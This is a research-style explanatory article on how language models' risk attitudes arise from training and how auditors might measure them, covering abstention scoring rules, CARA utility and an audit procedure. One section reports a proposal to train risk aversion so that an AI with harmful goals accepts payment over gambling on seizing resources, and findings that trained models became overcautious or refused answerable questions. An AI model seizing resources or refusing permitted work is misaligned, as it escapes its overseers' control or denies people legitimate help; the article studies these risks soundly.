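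To test that, researchers could train copies of one model with different ratios of w+ to w−, some on gambles with graded payoffs and some on ordinary mathematics problems. They would then have the copies choose between new gambles and sure payments. If the coin-flip calculation carries over to language models, the copies trained on gambles should take more risks as w+ rises. The copies trained on mathematics should differ much less in how they gamble, even if some give much more varied answers than others.

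## Can a trained model's risk attitude be predicted and audited?

Tests can measure a trained model's risk attitude in one kind of choice, and a model that is more cautious than others in one task is often more cautious in another. No test has yet shown that unequal learning from successes and failures caused such an attitude. Other parts of training also make models cautious, and a model may take a risk because it misjudges the odds.

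### Separating perceived risk from action

A doctor who sends a sick patient home may have underestimated the danger or knowingly accepted it. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, and in 100 people. Each model and person steered a drone through unpredictable wind, assigned hospital patients a level of urgency, and divided money among investments. In every task they also rated the danger from 0 to 100.

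The researchers sorted the decisions into five categories, from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (5), and estimated each model's average decision at each danger rating. They then averaged these estimates over all ratings to measure the model's risk attitude. A higher number meant the model acted more boldly at the same stated level of danger.

Most models were consistent within a task. Among trials with similar danger ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its usual decision almost every time and Grok 4 about 80% of the time. Five of the six models kept the same order, from most aggressive to most cautious, across all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the most aggressive model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Including Grok 4 lowers the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the others from 1.00 to 0.33, which is not statistically significant.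 An auditor who tested only the drone task could not have known which model would change rank in the others.

The danger ratings are also an imperfect measure of belief. In the drone task, the models gave them after the flight, so a rating may reflect how the flight went. Models may also use the scale differently. A model that habitually gives high ratings will look bold in every task, because it acts normally in situations it rates 70 for danger.

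The models' risk attitudes covered a much narrower range than people's. Sun and colleagues attribute this to alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and safe. But they acknowledge that they can't tell from behaviour alone whether the differences between models come from their data, architecture or training rewards.

### Other ways that training changes risk attitudes

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. These models could have learned caution from examples of careful advice, even if training weighted successes and failures equally.

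Training can also change whether a model has a coherent risk attitude. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* fitted many standard utility functions to models' choices between pairs of gambles, then used the best one to predict new choices.

| Model family | Before further training | Trained to follow instructions | Trained for reasoning or mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 94% | 60% |
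| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 83% | 74% |

The best utility function correctly predicted the Llama reasoning model's choices only 60% of the time, so its fitted risk parameters are a poor guide to what the model will do. A 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance did not detect the differences between the six models and rated them all as average.

Data from people can't safely replace tests of the finished model. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from more than 208,000 participants in psychology experiments and measured how well language models predicted them. Models predicted the responses less accurately after training to follow instructions or to reason. The average drop was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training, but the drop from instruction training grew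 from 0.02 in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The experiments covered many subjects besides risk, so they don't show which way risk attitudes moved.

### Penalties for wrong answers

When a model may decline to answer a question, answering is a gamble and declining is the sure alternative. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule with a threshold t, where a correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t, and declining scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering scores p − t on average, so a risk-neutral model should answer whenever p exceeds t.

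Unequal learning rates would change how confident a model must be before it answers. At t = 0.75, a correct answer adds 0.25 to the score and a wrong one subtracts 0.75, so a risk-neutral model needs 3:1 odds of being right, or a 75% chance. The required odds would rise to 9:1, or a 90% chance, if α− were three times α+, and fall to even odds if α+ were three times α−.

An overconfident model with no taste for risk could behave like that optimistic learner if it believed it had a 75% chance when it had 50%. An auditor therefore has to measure confidence separately. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does this by estimating the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain.

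*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's failure to abstain can be misleading evidence of its risk attitude. The researchers gave difficult multiple-choice science questions to six models from 2024 and told them the scoring rule. In one condition, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best, yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers offered the same payoffs for guessing which of four boxes held a prize, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could reject a bad bet on its own, but usually failed to when they also had to answer a question and judge their own confidence.

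Splitting the task into separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence and weighing the payoffs raised scores a great deal when penalties were high. With 1 point for a correct answer and a loss of 8 for a wrong one, GPT-4o's average score on the science questions rose from −3.21 to −0.05. When penalties were small, the split slightly lowered average scores because the models refused questions on which even a random guess would have gained points on average.

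The wording of the instructions can affect how often a model abstains more than the size of the penalty does. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on factual questions. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although it should have raised it.

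Moon also looked for choices that no risk attitude could explain. A model with fixed beliefs should never decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, one version did this on 40% of the questions. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right. Larger models may do better, as Moon notes that four frontier models in earlier work abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

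None of these experiments shows that asymmetric learning caused a model's risk attitude. They measured beliefs and choices after training, or compared models that had gone through several kinds of training at once. A model that refuses too often might have learned more from failures than from successes, but it might equally have copied cautious examples, underestimated its own knowledge or followed a cue in the prompt.

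### Does a trained attitude carry over to higher stakes?

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes that companies make their models risk-averse about money, computing power and other resources. An AI with harmful goals might then accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating rather than gamble on seizing much more. Companies can afford to train this attitude only with small sums, so it would have to carry over to enormous ones.

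Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with Qwen3-8B. They trained it on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it a safe option called "Cooperate" and a riskier one with stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger than those in training.

| Training on small gambles | Chose the safe option at astronomical stakes |
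|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked answers | about 70% |
| Imitating worked answers, some with tied options | about 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity instead of its weights | 39% |

The researchers found similar effects in larger and smaller Qwen models and in models from two other families. Even with the best methods, the model chose the riskier option about 30% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues say this is not consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. The prizes were only numbers in a prompt, and a model might act differently if it could really acquire the resources.

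*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* describes an attempt to make a model's risk attitude depend less on the form of the question. The researchers wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, which also said that it was "not timid" and would accept clearly good bets. They put these descriptions in the prompt of one copy of the model, then trained a second copy without them until its responses resembled those of the first. They used 960 open-ended situations for training and reserved choices between two options with numerical odds for testing.

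The researchers trained two Qwen and two Gemma models and compared them with models trained by the methods of Zhang and colleagues. They then changed the format of the decision, for example by hiding it in a longer task, replacing numerical odds with words such as "likely", or making the model act through a software tool. Across four such changes, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for the other methods. Each of these versions used the best of twelve character descriptions, so a developer who picked one in advance should expect somewhat lower rates. On the Gemma models, the other methods did as well or better.

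The training had side effects. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards to later ones, at least in their answers to test questions. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious. In a test of bets only slightly better than the safe alternative, it turned down every gamble without calculating. General knowledge scores hardly changed, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed either problem.

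### Two kinds of caution

Both projects trained their models towards constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), a standard form of risk aversion in economics. A CARA agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble with random payoff X is

−(1/a) × ln E[exp(−aX)]

where a sets how cautious the agent is. Both projects used a = 0.01 per dollar. Such an agent values a coin flip for $100 or nothing at $38, and so does an asymmetric learner with τ = 0.38. An auditor who tested only this gamble would think they had the same risk attitude.

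| Prize on the coin flip | Value to the CARA agent | Value to the asymmetric learner |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.88 | $3.80 |
| $100 | $38 | $38 |
| $1,000 | $69 | $380 |
| $10,000 | $69 | $3,800 |

For the CARA agent, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and beyond a few hundred dollars a larger prize adds almost nothing. The coin flip is therefore never worth more than −100 × ln 0.5, or about $69, where 0.5 is the chance of getting nothing. The asymmetric learner always values the flip at 38% of the prize.

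Even if asymmetric learning made a model cautious, it would be the wrong kind of caution for Forethought's proposal. The CARA agent would take a sure $231 over a 90% chance of any prize, however large. The asymmetric learner would want about 85% of the prize to give up the same chance, so buying its cooperation could cost almost as much as the resources it hoped to seize.

To tell the agents apart, an auditor has to multiply the payoffs. Adding $1,000 to both outcomes would not help, because each agent would value the gamble $1,000 higher.

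### Measuring the asymmetry

*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* gives a simple way to measure the strength of the asymmetry. The auditor varies the chance of winning until the agent values a gamble for a prize or nothing at exactly half the prize. If P is that chance, then

β = (2P − 1)/(1 − P)

where β is Gul's measure of disappointment aversion. The formula follows from the balance between upward and downward updates. At half the prize, a win exceeds the estimate by as much as a loss falls short of it, so the updates balance only if P/(1 − P) equals α−/α+, which is 1 + β. It also follows that τ = 1 − P. An agent that needs a 62% chance has a β of about 0.63 and a τ of 0.38, while a risk-neutral agent needs 50%.

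β is sensitive to small errors. If the true P is 62% but the auditor's measurement is off by 3.5 percentage points, the estimate of β could be as low as 0.41 or as high as 0.90. The corresponding range for τ is only 0.345 to 0.415, so τ is easier to compare between models.

The calculation also assumes that the agent values every dollar equally. The CARA agent doesn't, but with a $100 prize it would look like an asymmetric learner, because both would need a 62% chance of winning. Other prizes would distinguish them, because the CARA agent would need 51% for $10 and more than 99% for $1,000, while the asymmetric learner would still need 62%.

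*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* also describes a procedure that works when the agent doesn't value money in proportion to its amount. Instead of half the prize, the auditor uses an amount that the agent values halfway between two others, and finds it with three coin flips. The table shows the procedure for the same two agents.

| What the auditor finds | CARA agent | Asymmetric learner |
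|---|---|---|
| Value of a coin flip for $100 or $0 | $38.0 | $38.0 |
| Value of a coin flip for $100 or $38 | $64.3 | $61.6 |
| Value of a coin flip for $38 or $0 | $17.2 | $14.4 |
| Chance of the higher of the last two amounts that makes a gamble between them worth $38 | 50% | 62% |

The CARA agent's answer of 50% gives a β of zero, so its caution comes entirely from how it values money. The asymmetric learner's answer of 62% gives a nonzero β, which reveals its asymmetry. The procedure requires four precise measurements, and an error in an early one affects all the later ones.

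### An audit based on the possible causes

The following audit is inferred from how each cause works, and nobody has validated it on a language model. At every step, the auditor records the model's choices and asks the model what it expects each option to yield.

1. Offer gambles with stated odds, each in a new session.
2. Replace the stated odds with outcomes that the model learns from experience, and make it try every option equally often.
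3. Let the model choose freely, showing only the outcomes of the options it picks.
4. Repeat the free choices, but also show what the other options would have paid.
5. Make the better option worse partway through, or the worse one better.
6. Multiply all the payoffs by 100.

The table shows the behaviour expected when only one cause is present. "Bias" means a preference between a gamble and a sure payment equal to the gamble's average payoff.

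| Test | Asymmetric learning | Hot stove effect | Curved value of rewards | Perseverance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated odds | No bias | No bias | Bias | No bias |
| Learned odds, equal forced sampling | Bias | No bias | Bias | No bias |
| Free choice, only own outcomes shown | Bias | Avoids gambles | Bias | Repeats earlier choices |
| Free choice, all outcomes shown | Bias | No bias | Bias | Repeats earlier choices |
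| Change in the odds | Adapts at different speeds to good and bad changes | Misses improvements in options it avoids | Adapts equally fast to both | Slow to switch, even when its stated expectations are right |
| Payoffs multiplied by 100 | Same share of the prize | Still avoids gambles | Share of the prize changes | Payoffs may outweigh the habit |

Changing the odds is a useful test because it doesn't require a guaranteed payment. Suppose a learner has learning rates α+ = 0.3 and α− = 0.1, and sees every outcome of a machine that pays 0 or 1. If the machine's chance of paying rises from 20% to 80%, the learner's estimate moves, on average, halfway to its new value in about 2.3 plays. If the chance falls from 80% to 20%, this takes about 4.6 plays. With both rates at 0.2, it takes about 3.1 plays in either direction.

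A learner with confirmation bias would not fully match the first column. If it behaved as people do, its asymmetry would disappear during forced sampling and return when it could choose freely. The direction of its bias would also depend on which option it settled on first, so the auditor should start some runs with the gamble and others with the sure payment.

### Stated odds against experience

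Comparing the first two steps is the most direct test of whether a model's bias comes from how it learns within a prompt. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) made a similar comparison in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, using 20 language models and 360 people. They described each gamble either by its odds or by a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs.

The leading reasoning models chose almost like an agent that maximises its average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1, and their choices changed only moderately when they saw lists of payoffs. Conversational models were much less like that agent, with correlations below 0.5, and their choices changed greatly when they saw the lists. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of this difference, so it is another possible cause for an auditor to consider besides the weights on successes and failures.

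A gap between the two formats can have causes other than asymmetric learning. For example, a list for a 70% chance of $100 might contain 15 wins in 20, which makes the gamble look better than its description. An auditor can avoid this by using lists whose frequencies match the stated odds exactly. Some models may also miscount or wrongly average a long list. The question about expected payoffs helps detect such errors, because a model that reports the right average and still avoids the gamble has probably not misjudged its value.

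Finding no gap is also hard to interpret. A capable model can count the wins in its prompt and calculate the average, so it may show no bias in a short game even if it would develop one over a long task with scattered feedback.

### Making the measurements reliable

Small changes in presentation can distort measurements of a model's risk attitude. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees. But moving an option within the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a plainly worse third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two.

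These shifts rarely changed a model's ranking of the options unless it was almost indifferent between them. But an auditor finds a certainty equivalent by looking for the point of indifference, so each choice should appear in both orders and in several wordings. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* gives a reason to change the format too, because a model that passes an audit when choosing from a menu of options may gamble its whole budget when it can choose any amount.

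For models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the model's scores for the possible answers just before it picks one. The difference between the scores for "A" and "B" shows which answer the model favors and how strongly, so the auditor doesn't have to repeat the question hundreds of times. This works when the model must answer at once with a single letter, but a model that reasons first might choose differently.

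An auditor can test a language model over thousands of rounds and restart it with no memory of earlier games, whereas a person would get tired and remember them. With enough runs, the auditor can separate unequal learning rates from perseverance much more reliably than a psychologist can with a few hundred human choices.

The auditor should hold out some gambles and check whether the fitted explanation predicts the model's choices on them better than simple rules do, such as always taking the sure payment or repeating the last choice. If it doesn't, the fitted τ only summarizes the earlier games, which may also have been true of the learning rates fitted to Claude 1.3.

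### What training records would add

These tests can show how a model behaves now, but different kinds of training can produce the same behaviour. One model might decline a coin flip for $100 in favour of a sure $40 because its training on gambles gave failures more weight than successes. Another might do so because it was trained to imitate cautious answers. After training, both may decline the flip even when they see the odds for the first time. An auditor might then attribute the first model's attitude to a curved value of rewards, where each extra dollar adds less value, although unequal training weights had caused it.

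Training records would let the auditor check for such causes directly. The most useful records would show whether the training tasks involved chance, whether rewards were graded or binary, how much weight successes and failures received, whether the algorithm rescaled rewards within each group of answers, and whether anyone deliberately trained a risk attitude.

With these records, the auditor could predict the model's choices before testing it. For example, a model trained on gambles with successes weighted three times as heavily as failures should prefer a 50% chance of $100 to a sure $60.

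Saved copies from different stages of training would help an auditor find when a model's risk attitude changed. Moon, for example, used models whose developers had published versions from three successive stages. If a model became more cautious between two versions, the auditor usually still would not know why, because the data, the rewards and the algorithm often change together.
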